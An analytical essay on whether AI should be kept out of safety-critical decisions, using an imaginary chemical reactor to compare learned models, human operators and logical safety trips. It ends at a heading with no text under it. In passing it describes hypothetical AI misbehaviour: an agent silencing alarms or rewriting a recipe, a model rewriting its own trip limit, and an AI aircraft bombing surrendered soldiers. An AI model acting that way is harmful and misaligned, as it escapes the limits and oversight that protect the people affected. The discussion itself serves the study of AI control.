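# Whether AI should be kept out of safety-critical decisions, and whether people or logical systems should keep control

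## The proposal and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes software, drafts engineering documents and solves technical problems. Companies and governments are now deciding how far it should also run machinery, vehicles and weapons. One proposal would let AI create content and solve problems, but leave anything that could kill people to humans or to control systems whose rules an engineer can read and check. Opponents reply that whoever or whatever makes a decision best should make it, and that this will sometimes be AI, even where lives are at stake.

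The proposal has no single author, and versions of it appear in largely unrelated fields. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper from operations research (the mathematics of planning, scheduling and allocating resources), applies it to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Such a model produces the most plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. That works well for drafting, summarizing and brainstorming, but it is a liability when enforcing a safety rule that admits no exceptions, because a plausible action can still break the rule. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineers, makes a similar proposal. It recommends using AI to diagnose problems in unfamiliar code and compare possible designs, but prohibits AI from finalizing security-critical decisions or settling a program's architecture, which need a person's sign-off. Most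 decisions about software architecture don't put lives at risk, so the guidelines set a much lower bar for keeping AI out than "could kill people".

The computer engineer Robert Marks put the proposal more bluntly on a Dallas radio show, in an exchange that appears in Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2024). He said that anyone who hands a potentially dangerous operation to AI "is really stupid". A few sentences later, he asked only that nobody put AI in charge of everything without human oversight. Keeping AI away from a dangerous machine is a different policy from letting AI run the machine while somebody watches. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts the two in sequence. The first step is to limit where, when and how AI enters the decision-making part of a control loop. Wherever it does enter, there should be a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot act until a person approves.

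### What counts as AI, and what counts as safety-critical

A safety-critical decision is a choice in which an error can directly cause death, serious injury or major physical damage. Some writers apply the term to whole fields instead. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, writes of safety-critical domains and includes harm to the environment. It says machine learning has trouble providing the reliability these domains need, behaviour that people can interpret, and a way to intervene in the system's internal workings while it runs. Single decisions are a better unit for this argument because one refinery involves thousands of choices and only some of them can hurt anybody. The word "directly" excludes tasks such as writing an operating manual, which the proposal would let AI do, because a wrong number in the manual injures nobody until somebody acts on it.

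A learned model is a system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that people wrote. A logical control system is a program or circuit that follows rules people wrote, so an engineer can inspect its response to each input. Both can return the same output for the same input every time, as long as nobody retrains the model. They differ in whether an engineer can read them and predict their response to an input nobody has tried. An engineer can do this with rules such as "if the pressure reaches 10 bar, close the valve", at least while there are few of them, but not with the numbers inside a neural network, even though every number can be printed out.

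An AI agent is a learned model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending commands to other machines.

Official usage does not match these terms. In their 2025 guidance on industrial control, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the American and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies, count some systems that involve no learning as AI. These include ladder logic (a long-established way of programming factory controllers) and some automatic shutdown systems. The slogan "keep AI out of safety" nearly always means "keep learned models out", but under the agencies' usage it would also mean removing those shutdown systems, which is the opposite of what its supporters want. The software engineer David Parnas made a related complaint in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that the label "AI" hides the mechanism, which may be a well-structured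 algorithm that can be shown to work or a set of rules of thumb with unknown limits. He advised asking the developers which it is.

### One reactor, four arrangements

An imaginary reactor in a chemical plant helps distinguish the possibilities. It is a steel vessel holding a reacting mixture. A jacket around the vessel heats the mixture until the reaction starts, then carries away the heat the reaction produces. A pump feeds in fresh reactant. More feed means more product, but if the feed is too fast for the cooling, temperature and pressure rise together until the vessel bursts.

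Three things bear on the feed:

- A learned model, which engineers trained on several years of the plant's records, takes in the temperature, pressure and flow and sets the feed rate every few seconds.
- An operator watches the same readings on a screen and can take over by hand.
- A separate trip, with its own pressure sensor and its own valve, closes the feed at a fixed pressure, say 10 bar. No signal from the model can reach it.

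Engineers call a trip device like this one a safety instrumented system, which is a separate logical control system that brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

If the learned model is removed, the plant runs with AI absent. An ordinary controller or the operator sets the feed, and the trip stays as it was. "Absent" describes only the running of the plant, since engineers may still have used language models in their own work. Researchers at the University of York say these models could model the system, analyse its hazards, draw out its requirements, help write the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe enough) and analyse accidents. Under the proposal, all of these tasks count as content and problem-solving.

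When AI advises, the model calculates a feed rate and shows it on the screen, and the operator chooses whether to enter it. This is decision support, in which the AI's output informs or recommends and a person formally decides. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, an article for engineers who work on the hazards of such plants, has the subtitle "Helpful ― Not Authoritative" and gives AI three roles, as idea generator, drafting assistant and analytical support. A plant could also connect the model to the feed valve but require the operator to press a button to approve each change. This arrangement, called a human in the loop, still counts as advising because the valve doesn't move until the operator approves.

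In the plant as first described, AI acts within limits that something else enforces. The model adjusts the valve hundreds of times an hour, and nobody approves each change. Its commands take effect even when they are wrong, until the pressure reaches 10 bar and the limit overrides them. Runtime assurance is a more elaborate version of the same idea, in which a simple trusted monitor replaces a complex controller's command when that command would be unsafe.

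The AI is in sole control if the plant removes both the trip and the operator's override. Keeping the trip does not change this if the model can alter the trip's pressure setting, because a limit the model can rewrite does not protect against the model. An operator in the control room counts as a check only if they have both the means and the time to stop the feed.

The proposal clearly allows a plant where AI is absent or only advises, and rules out one where AI has sole control. Its supporters can disagree about a plant where a learned model sets the feed rate and a logical system trips the plant at 10 bar. On a strict reading, the model should not set the feed rate even with the trip in place, because the feed rate can kill people. On a looser reading, it may, because the decision that protects the town from an explosion is the one at 10 bar, and the logical system already makes it. Both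 readings fit the words "keep dangerous things under human or logical control".

### Three places to draw the line

People who want AI kept out also differ on what they would exclude. The simplest test is what the AI is used for. It rules out AI in weapons or, in Marks's version, in any dangerous operation, regardless of how the system works or how well. The reactor's learned model fails this test even if it is tiny and has never made a mistake.

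Another test is which type of technology is used. Missy Cummings, who directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, applies it to generative AI, which composes text, images or other output. In the lecture covered by Elon University's *Missy Cummings shows risks of unfettered AI in Voices of Discovery lecture*, she said that nothing in generative AI should be let loose "without a human babysitter". A ban of this sort would allow the reactor's model if it is a small network that turns three readings into one number, but would not allow a chatbot to do the same job.

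A proposal can also combine the tests, which makes the ban narrower. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, argues that government agencies and non-governmental organizations should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, on the spot or remotely, until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (fluent but false outputs). The ban would not cover an older image-recognition network in a missile, or a language model that drafts the missile's maintenance manual.

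Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would restrict AI according to its generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks one system can take on. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), he opposed developing general superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most tasks, until somebody can prove that a safety mechanism will hold at any level of intelligence. He doubts that such a proof is possible. He thought that narrow AI, built for one task, could deliver most of the benefits people want, and gave the examples "develop a drug, drive a car". Driving involves a series of safety-critical decisions, so Yampolskiy's position allows a use of AI that Marks's rule forbids.

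The reasoning behind this concerns how systems fail. Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy, speaking in Seoul in September 2026, argued that a narrow system tends to fail within its limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways, which its developers may not be able to predict. The reactor's model can set the feed too high or too low. A general agent with access to the plant's computers might do that too, or it might rewrite the recipe, silence an alarm or email a supplier. Yampolskiy's concern begins with the move from tools, which stay under a person's direction, to agents with access to email, bank accounts and other systems.

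He wants to regulate narrow tools as little as possible only when a user chooses them and they harm nobody else. A car would not qualify, because it can easily harm others. He also expects AI developers to show that their products are safe, as makers of cars, aircraft and medicines must. He accepts that his condition for superintelligence amounts to a ban.

### Fitts's list

The question of what to leave to people and what to machines is much older than learned models. A Financial Times column on who should have the final say over AI, which ran in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, refers back to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951. Fitts was leading a group of ten psychologists who were planning research for American air traffic control and needed a way to divide the future system's work between people and machines. *Human Engineering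 for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared the two ability by ability.

They concluded that people were better at detecting faint signals, such as the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. People were also better at recognizing patterns under changed conditions, such as their own car when it is dusty and seen from an odd angle. They were better at improvising, recalling the right experience and judging by it, and reasoning inductively from a mass of data to a new principle. Machines were better at responding fast and with force, doing routine work, computing and deducing, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing several things at once.

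The group also set out four possible control systems, ordered by how much the person does: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and control mainly by people, with good displays and computers to help. These resemble the reactor's four arrangements, except that the reactor's depend on what can stop the learned model. That question did not come up in 1951.

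On safety, the group wrote that machines should, as a rule, monitor people, which may surprise anyone who associates the list with keeping humans in charge. They wanted checking equipment that would make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to break a basic safety rule, such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Like a reactor's trip, this equipment would enforce a safety limit automatically, but on the operator rather than the reactor.

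Fitts and colleagues qualified their list by warning that nobody could foresee what machines people would build later. The machines they had in mind followed rules that a designer had put in, and could try only as many kinds of solution as the designer had planned for. They noted that nobody had yet built a machine that could reason inductively. A learned model does something very close to that when it derives its rule for the feed rate from years of plant records. It can also recognize patterns, another strength on the human side of the list. But it lacks the written rules that made the machines of 1951 easy to check, so it doesn't fit in either the human or the machine column.

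## The case for keeping AI out

The case for exclusion starts from this lack of written rules. Pieced together from its main proponents, the argument runs:

- A learned model has no specification (a precise statement of what a system must and must not do), so nobody can check whether it is correct.
- Its errors are hard to predict.
- It gives wrong answers as fluently as right ones.
- In safety-critical uses, a single error can be irreversible.
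- Therefore, a learned model should not make safety-critical decisions.

Parnas argued mainly for the premise about specifications, and Cummings argued mainly for the premises about prediction and fluency. Marks stated the conclusion most bluntly but didn't stick to it.

### Programs without a specification

Parnas learned about AI as a student in the 1960s from some of the field's founders. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* he recalls them as clever people with a "Try it and fix it" attitude to programming. His engineering teachers instead analysed a problem with physics and mathematics before they built anything, so they could say why the result would work. A program developed by trial and error may also work, but its programmers can rarely say under what conditions it will fail.

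One of Parnas's examples is a doctoral thesis about an AI program that generated parsers, which are programs that break a text into its grammatical parts. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought the thesis was good because the program solved a practical problem. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, thought it was bad because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that it handled fewer than the known mathematical methods did. Parnas agreed with Floyd. He wants every program to have a documented range of use and to warn anyone who uses it outside that range.

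That parser program used rules of thumb, which Parnas objects to whether a person writes them or a machine learns them. He counts machine learning as a heuristic method, which can fail in unusual situations or when based on incomplete or biased experience. By the same standard, he would have to reject a hand-written controller that programmers have patched for twenty years until nobody understands it, even though anyone can read every line. His 2017 claim that conventional algorithms outperform neural networks no longer holds for recognizing images or handling language.

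A learned model can still have a partial specification. For the reactor, engineers can write down the most important requirement, that the pressure must stay below what the vessel can bear. They can test the learned model against that requirement, but they lack a proof that it will always comply. Recognizing things is harder to specify. Parnas recalls that early AI researchers asked people how they told an "8" from a "B", and the rules people offered failed when programmed. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognizing a pedestrian either, so a human driver also works without a specification. Parnas's answer is that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will balk when following a rule would mean doing something stupid, while a computer will follow it anyway.

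He allows two exceptions. A program may use a rule of thumb to choose among answers that are all acceptable, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or show that none exists. A learned model could therefore pick the reactor's feed rate from a range that a sound calculation has shown to be safe. This is close to the looser reading of the proposal, under which AI may act within limits that something else enforces.

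### Cummings and hallucination

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, would ban generative AI from weapons even as an assistive tool, so her ban would cover a chatbot that only recommends targets to an officer. She would extend the ban to every safety-critical system, meaning any that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. She does not object to generative AI for translation, brainstorming or back-office work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objects to using generative AI in targeting, including in decision support. She thinks the debate about human oversight distracts from the flaw in the technology itself, which is that it makes things up.

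Cummings acknowledges that researchers disagree about what causes hallucinations. Some blame gaps in what the model has learned, which show when a situation is unlike its training data. They try to catch hallucinations by measuring how uncertain the model is. Others think hallucinations are unavoidable in any system that generates whatever output its training data make most likely. Cummings doubts that anyone can eradicate them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that supports her, in which Xu and colleagues show that no large language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. The proof does not show how rare hallucinations could be on the inputs that a particular machine will receive.

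So she asks instead for a way to predict hallucinations. If designers knew that a driverless car tended to see phantom obstacles among the shadows in tunnels, for example, they could give it brighter headlights there. She would lift the ban only when people can predict both when a hallucination is likely and how large the error will be. The body of her paper adds a requirement missing from the abstract, a science of testing and certification with physical test ranges. She wants the ranges because of an objection she raises to her own argument, that these systems can't mature without exposure to the real world and that nobody should use a battlefield to provide it.

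Much of her evidence that generative AI can't plan, calculate or reason about space comes from tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and no longer describes the best systems. This doesn't weaken her condition, which concerns whether a model's errors follow a pattern people can find, not how often they occur. The condition would rule out a model that errs once in ten thousand answers with no pattern anyone can find, though it might allow one that errs often but only in tunnels.

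Researchers have made some progress toward predicting when AI will be wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports a signal that appears inside language models before they generate a wrong answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a model's internal states to predict its mistakes, but it mainly measures how well the method ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. An engineer would also need to know where on that ranking to trigger an alarm and how many false alarms would result. Neither result comes close to enabling a commander to know in advance when a weapon will misjudge its target.

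### Whether the problem is only generative

AI systems other than chatbots also make unpredictable errors. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, concludes in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025) that the concern applies to any weapon that relies on machine learning for critical functions, and that generative AI makes it worse. Tests can't cover every situation such a weapon might meet. Cummings uses the word "hallucination" for driverless cars that brake for obstacles that aren't there. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she attributes half of the driverless-car crashes in Californian data from 2023 to possible false detections. In these crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. About 30% of crashes between human drivers also happen that way, so some of the driverless-car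 crashes may have had other causes.

If unpredictability is the reason for a ban, a ban on generative AI alone is too narrow, but a ban on all learned models is too wide, because some are much easier to check than others. If each of the three sensors that feed the reactor's model can report 1,000 different values, there are a billion combinations, and a computer can run a small model on every one of them. An engineer would then know how the model responds to any set of readings, though not how the plant behaves over an hour of successive adjustments. A 20-word instruction to a language model, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10<sup>80</sup> possible versions, which is too many to test.

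Marks argued more generally in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), a short book on military AI, that as a system grows steadily more complex, the number of situations its designers must consider can grow exponentially. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. This applies to both hand-written software and learned models. He gave the land mine, which explodes when something presses on it, as an example of an autonomous weapon that is easy to test. Predictability doesn't make a weapon safe, though, since a mine does exactly what its makers expect and kills whoever steps on it.

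Cummings's position on bans has softened, or at least become harder to summarize. In her 2026 paper, she calls a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs smart home devices and plans routes for airliners. She recommends rigorous testing and human certification instead. That argument concerns AI in general, and she still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, so the two papers are compatible. However, someone who had read only the later one would think she supports strict certification.

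### Fluent mistakes

A language model often gives no sign that it doesn't know an answer, whereas a nervous trainee usually does. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* describes cases in which a model gives real weight to the correct concept internally but outputs something else. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight configurations of recent models on questions where a familiar association competes with a detail in the prompt. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and many of the errors persisted even when the model could answer the relevant factual questions correctly one at a time. An operator who tested the model's factual knowledge beforehand would therefore have learned little about whether it would use that knowledge.

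Part of this may be fixable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kalai and colleagues, who found that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Developers could change the scoring, but they would also have to show users how uncertain the model is, because a model can have accurate internal probabilities and still present every answer in the same tone.

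The premise needs rewording before it fits other learned models. The reactor's model, for example, outputs a number, which has no tone. But these models can also be wrong without warning. Cummings describes an image-recognition system that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. A logical controller with a broken sensor will also issue a wrong command without warning, but an engineer can work out beforehand what a false reading would do and fit a second sensor.

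Parnas also worries that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people come to depend on them. When such a program fails, its users may not notice, or they may notice but not know how to carry on without it. On this view, a lower error rate does not necessarily make a system safer to rely on.

### When one error is enough

Parnas thinks AI is least risky where a wrong answer, or no answer, is acceptable. In safety-critical decisions, neither is acceptable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, and average accuracy gives them all the same weight.

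Cummings's example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her, and lost track of her once she was underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it was about the worst thing the car could have done. Cummings thinks a human driver would be unlikely to do the same.

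But the first driver in that accident was human, and the pedestrian could not undo that collision either. The task itself makes mistakes irreversible, which raises the standard for whatever makes the decision, including people and logical systems. Another of Cummings's examples is the American bombing of an Iraqi plant in 1991. The plant had a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory, but the US said it was making biological weapons. Cummings uses the case to show that such a decision takes more judgment than any AI has. But people made that decision, and whether the plant was a legitimate target is still disputed, so the case also raises doubts about human judgment.

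### Marks's two policies

Marks made two remarks on the radio that imply different decisions about the reactor. His warning against handing AI anything dangerous would mean removing the learned model, while his call for human oversight would mean leaving it running with an operator watching. Between the two remarks, Mind Matters reports, the conversation turned to HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks says HAL was programmed to put the mission above the astronauts' lives. A logical control system programmed with the wrong priority would be just as deadly, so HAL is a poor argument for excluding learned models in particular.

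His book is closer to the milder remark, and in places even milder. Marks argues in it that the United States must keep developing lethal AI. He wants people to supervise these weapons "when possible", but accepts full autonomy where an enemy jams communications, or where two drone swarms fight so fast that responses must come within milliseconds. He expects driverless cars always to kill some people, because programmers cannot foresee every situation, such as a car mistaking a windblown plastic bag for a deer. But he would consider adopting them once they kill significantly fewer people than human drivers do. The book came out before the broadcast, so he may have changed his mind. More likely, he overstated his view in the blunt sentence on the radio, and his real policy is supervision wherever it is practical.

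The slide is easy to make because the premises, that a learned model can fail without warning and do permanent harm, don't settle which policy follows. Concluding that the model should not decide also requires believing that a human supervisor would miss too many of the failures, and that whoever decides in the model's place would do better.

### Human error as the familiar kind

Human operators seem to fail the same tests. People have no specification, can be confidently wrong, and can make fatal errors. If these are reasons to exclude learned models, they also seem to be reasons to exclude pilots and surgeons.

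The best reply is that people have long experience of dealing with human mistakes. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make this case in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what somebody knows. They increase with fatigue and distraction, and they often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs the operation and count the instruments afterwards. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with undiminished confidence. When a person does this, others take it as a sign that something is seriously wrong and tend to keep them away from important decisions. Schneier and Sanders want the same caution for AI, which they would confine to uses that suit its abilities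 rather than ban.

They admit that the contrast between human and model errors isn't absolute. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it does people's answers in opinion polls. Models' errors may also be less random than they looked in early 2025. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that models go wrong mainly where a familiar association competes with a detail in the prompt. If so, engineers have at least one place to look for errors, much as hospital managers know to watch for mistakes at the end of a long shift.

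Proponents of exclusion can still point out that knowledge of human error remains useful for decades, because tired people in 2026 make much the same mistakes as tired people did in 1951. But developers replace their AI models every few months, and a safeguard designed for one model's failures may not work for the next model.

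## The case for human control

If learned models are kept out of safety-critical decisions, people are the obvious candidates to make them instead. People make fatal mistakes too, but several arguments for human control don't depend on people making fewer of them. Somebody must answer for a death, and the people affected need somebody to argue with. A person can also refuse an order, or notice that a system is in a situation its designers didn't plan for.

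### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary idea that people can fairly be blamed only for what they controlled, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among alternatives. With most machines, the operating manual determines who had control. It specifies how the machine will respond, so an operator who switches the machine on accepts the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same reasoning applies to simple objects such as candles, whose manuals are unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely to blame, unless the candle exploded.

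Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its camera which terrain is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Since nobody can read a neural network's rules, its trainer can only test its behaviour from outside, and if the network keeps learning in use, those tests may become outdated. A system that learns by trial and error must also make some errors to improve. Neither the programmer nor the operator therefore has enough control to be fairly blamed, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

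Matthias argues that having an expert check every decision wouldn't close the responsibility gap, because some machines have more information than their operators, while others are too fast or handle too many variables for a person to supervise. One of his examples is the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about the same gap, but Matthias doesn't conclude that people should take back control. He thinks society can't do without learning machines and wants morality and law to find a new way of dealing with responsibility.

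The gap is narrower for the reactor's model if engineers train it once and then leave it alone. They can test it for months, and the results will still apply afterwards. This lets them estimate how often the model goes wrong, even though they can't explain every feed rate. Matthias seems too strict in rejecting statistics as an answer. He argues that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular elevator. But a surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred is still responsible for deciding to operate, and an engineer can be responsible in the same way for connecting the model.

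The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war and reached a harder conclusion. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers whom to charge instead:

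- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control its choices, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
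- The machine itself is no use as a defendant, because punishment requires something that can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that machines ever will.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Enemies deserve at least that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is wrong because nobody can answer for its choices. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who can choose whom to shoot but doesn't understand enough to bear the blame.

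Sparrow's case for excusing the officer is the weakest part of his argument. Most people do blame officers who send children to fight, partly because the children can't answer for what they do. An officer who releases a weapon knowing it might bomb prisoners has also made a choice that a court can judge. But if the officer had good reason to trust the weapon, there may be nobody to blame, just as nobody is to blame in another of Matthias's examples, where a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Sparrow tolerates such accidents in war as exceptions, but he doesn't tolerate a weapon that typically causes them. His argument therefore depends heavily on how well people can predict what the weapon will do.

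Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each lethal action would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armed forces to drop the requirement eventually because of speed and jammed communications, the same reasons that lead Marks to accept full autonomy. Even while the requirement lasts, approval may not be enough. A fighter pilot who fires because an AI has labelled an aircraft as hostile makes the final decision, but bases it mostly on the AI's label.

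### The person nearest the accident

The main objection to human control is that a company can close the responsibility gap on paper by naming an operator as the responsible person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic quoted in the Straits Times column, calls the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, whether or not anybody intended it.

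Suppose a reactor's automatic trip has failed, and the operator is the only protection. At four in the morning the learned model sets the feed too high, and the vessel bursts 40 seconds later. Investigators correctly find that the operator could have pressed the stop button. But the operator would have had to spot one bad setting among hundreds that hour, and nobody had explained which conditions the model handles badly. Blaming the operator is unfair, and it leaves the next operator with the same screen and 40 seconds to react.

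Defenders of human control can argue that responsibility requires real authority, time and information, so it is not enough to appoint any employee to take the blame. The operator must be able to stop the feed without asking permission or risking their job, have enough time to understand what is happening, and be able to see whatever they need to judge it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* sets similar requirements for being in control of anything: a working way to sense, decide and intervene, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with disturbances.

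If the operator could not have prevented an accident, whoever designed the job is responsible for it. Many jobs that companies describe as human oversight would leave the operator in that position. Experiments on automation bias suggest that even operators who have the means to prevent an accident may not use them.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to say more precisely what real control involves. They draw on a theory of free will on which people control their actions when the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia lacks this control if they see a reason to go outside, such as a neighbour who needs help in the street, but can't act on it. The philosophers apply the theory to people and machines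 working together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking requires the whole system to respond, in a way people can verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. Good results don't prove that a system meets this requirement. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by using snow in the background, because most of its training photographs of wolves contained snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

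Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or to be nearby. A commander might meet the tracing condition hours before an attack, while someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. Similarly in law, some forms of civil liability need only a fairly simple causal link, so a company might have to pay for an explosion it could not have foreseen. Criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, which the operator with 40 seconds did not have.

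The reactor meets the tracking condition if the model cuts the feed when the mixture overheats. It meets the tracing condition if the operator knows the model's limits, has time to step in and accepts the blame for failing to. If temperature and pressure always rose together in the plant's records, however, the model might have learned to respond to pressure alone. If the pressure sensor then stuck at 6 bar while the mixture heated up, the model would keep the feed running. The reactor would fail the tracking condition for the same reason as the wolf classifier. It may still meet the tracing condition if the operator knew about this weakness and agreed to run the plant anyway, but the feed would not be under meaningful human control even though the operator could be blamed.

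The opposite can happen in a plant that has never had an accident. The model responds correctly to every mixture the plant uses. Its engineers know that nobody has tested it on a new catalyst due next month, but they assume the operator will watch for trouble. The operator accepts that duty but believes the model can cope with any catalyst. Tracking holds for now, but tracing fails because nobody both knows about the gap in testing and feels responsible for watching the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. At the reactor, a conversation and some training might be enough to fix it.

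### Refusing, noticing and contesting

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions for such control. Protection then has to come from other people. An order to fire on a crowd normally passes through officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, and replacing them with a machine that always obeys removes that protection.

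Developers can train AI to refuse too, and chatbots already refuse some requests. But whoever controls the training decides what the AI will refuse, and one update can remove the refusal from every copy, whereas a commander has to win soldiers over one at a time. This is an advantage of relying on people, but not a dependable one, because soldiers often obey unlawful orders.

People can also notice things that a system cannot detect. The reactor's model receives three readings, while the operator may smell solvent or hear from a delivery driver that the reactant came from a new supplier. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, is the best-known example of somebody doubting a system in this way. However, an operator in another city who sees only the same three readings has much less of an advantage.

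Contesting a decision matters most when it singles somebody out. Someone refused a bank loan can ask for the reason, point out a missing fact and demand another look. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV wrote that when algorithms influence decisions about credit, hiring and access to services, those decisions must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight", OSV News reports. This requires reasons that the person affected can examine and a human with the power to change the decision, though a human doesn't always have to make the original one. A written rule may supply those reasons better than an official's hunch.

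### The pope's address to AI scientists

Leo made several of these arguments on October 30, 2026, when he addressed AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organized the meeting, whose participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, Leo said that "certain decisions must never be delegated" and that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

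He also objected to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he called machines tools because they feel neither joy nor pain and don't know from within what responsibility means. Sparrow gives a similar reason for not holding the machine responsible, but he would often excuse its human creators, while Leo holds them responsible.

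As Marks did on the radio, Leo calls for both a ban and oversight. The ban, "never delegated", is the stricter demand. His wording partly answers Elish's objection because it asks for effective and informed oversight, which a person without time or information could not provide.

When there is too little time for human judgement, Pope Leo questions the need for speed. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) reports that his encyclical challenges the pressure to make military decisions faster. An army can often take longer over a list of targets, at some military disadvantage, but an overheating reactor limits how long its operators have to respond.

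### If AI became more accurate than people

Suppose human operators at a group of reactors cause three deaths a decade, and a learned model would cause one. If that estimate properly includes unusual situations, people's ability to notice problems the model misses is not a reason to keep them in control, because the model causes fewer deaths even when its misses are counted. It could be a reason only if unusual situations are too rare for anyone to have measured them.

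The right to contest a decision still holds, but it doesn't require a person to operate a chemical plant's controls, because nobody can lodge an appeal in the seconds between one feed setting and the next. The plant's neighbours can challenge the choice of model or the pressure limit before the plant opens, and demand an explanation after an accident. The argument that people can refuse unlawful orders also holds, and may grow stronger, since a more capable machine would carry out such orders more effectively. But this argument matters far more for armies and police forces than for chemical plants.

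Somebody must be answerable, however accurate the model is. At the reactor, that could be the engineer who approved the model, provided they understood it and had the authority to reject it. Keeping an operator at the valve just to have somebody to blame would lead to two more deaths a decade, and the neighbours would probably prefer the safer plant. Sparrow would not give up answerability for fewer deaths in the case of weapons, because he treats it as a condition of killing anybody justly, not as a benefit to weigh against others. Treating weapons differently from reactors is easier to defend than his whole argument. A death at the reactor is an accident that everybody was trying to prevent, but a weapon is meant to kill people, and somebody should have to decide that they will die.

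## The case for logical control systems

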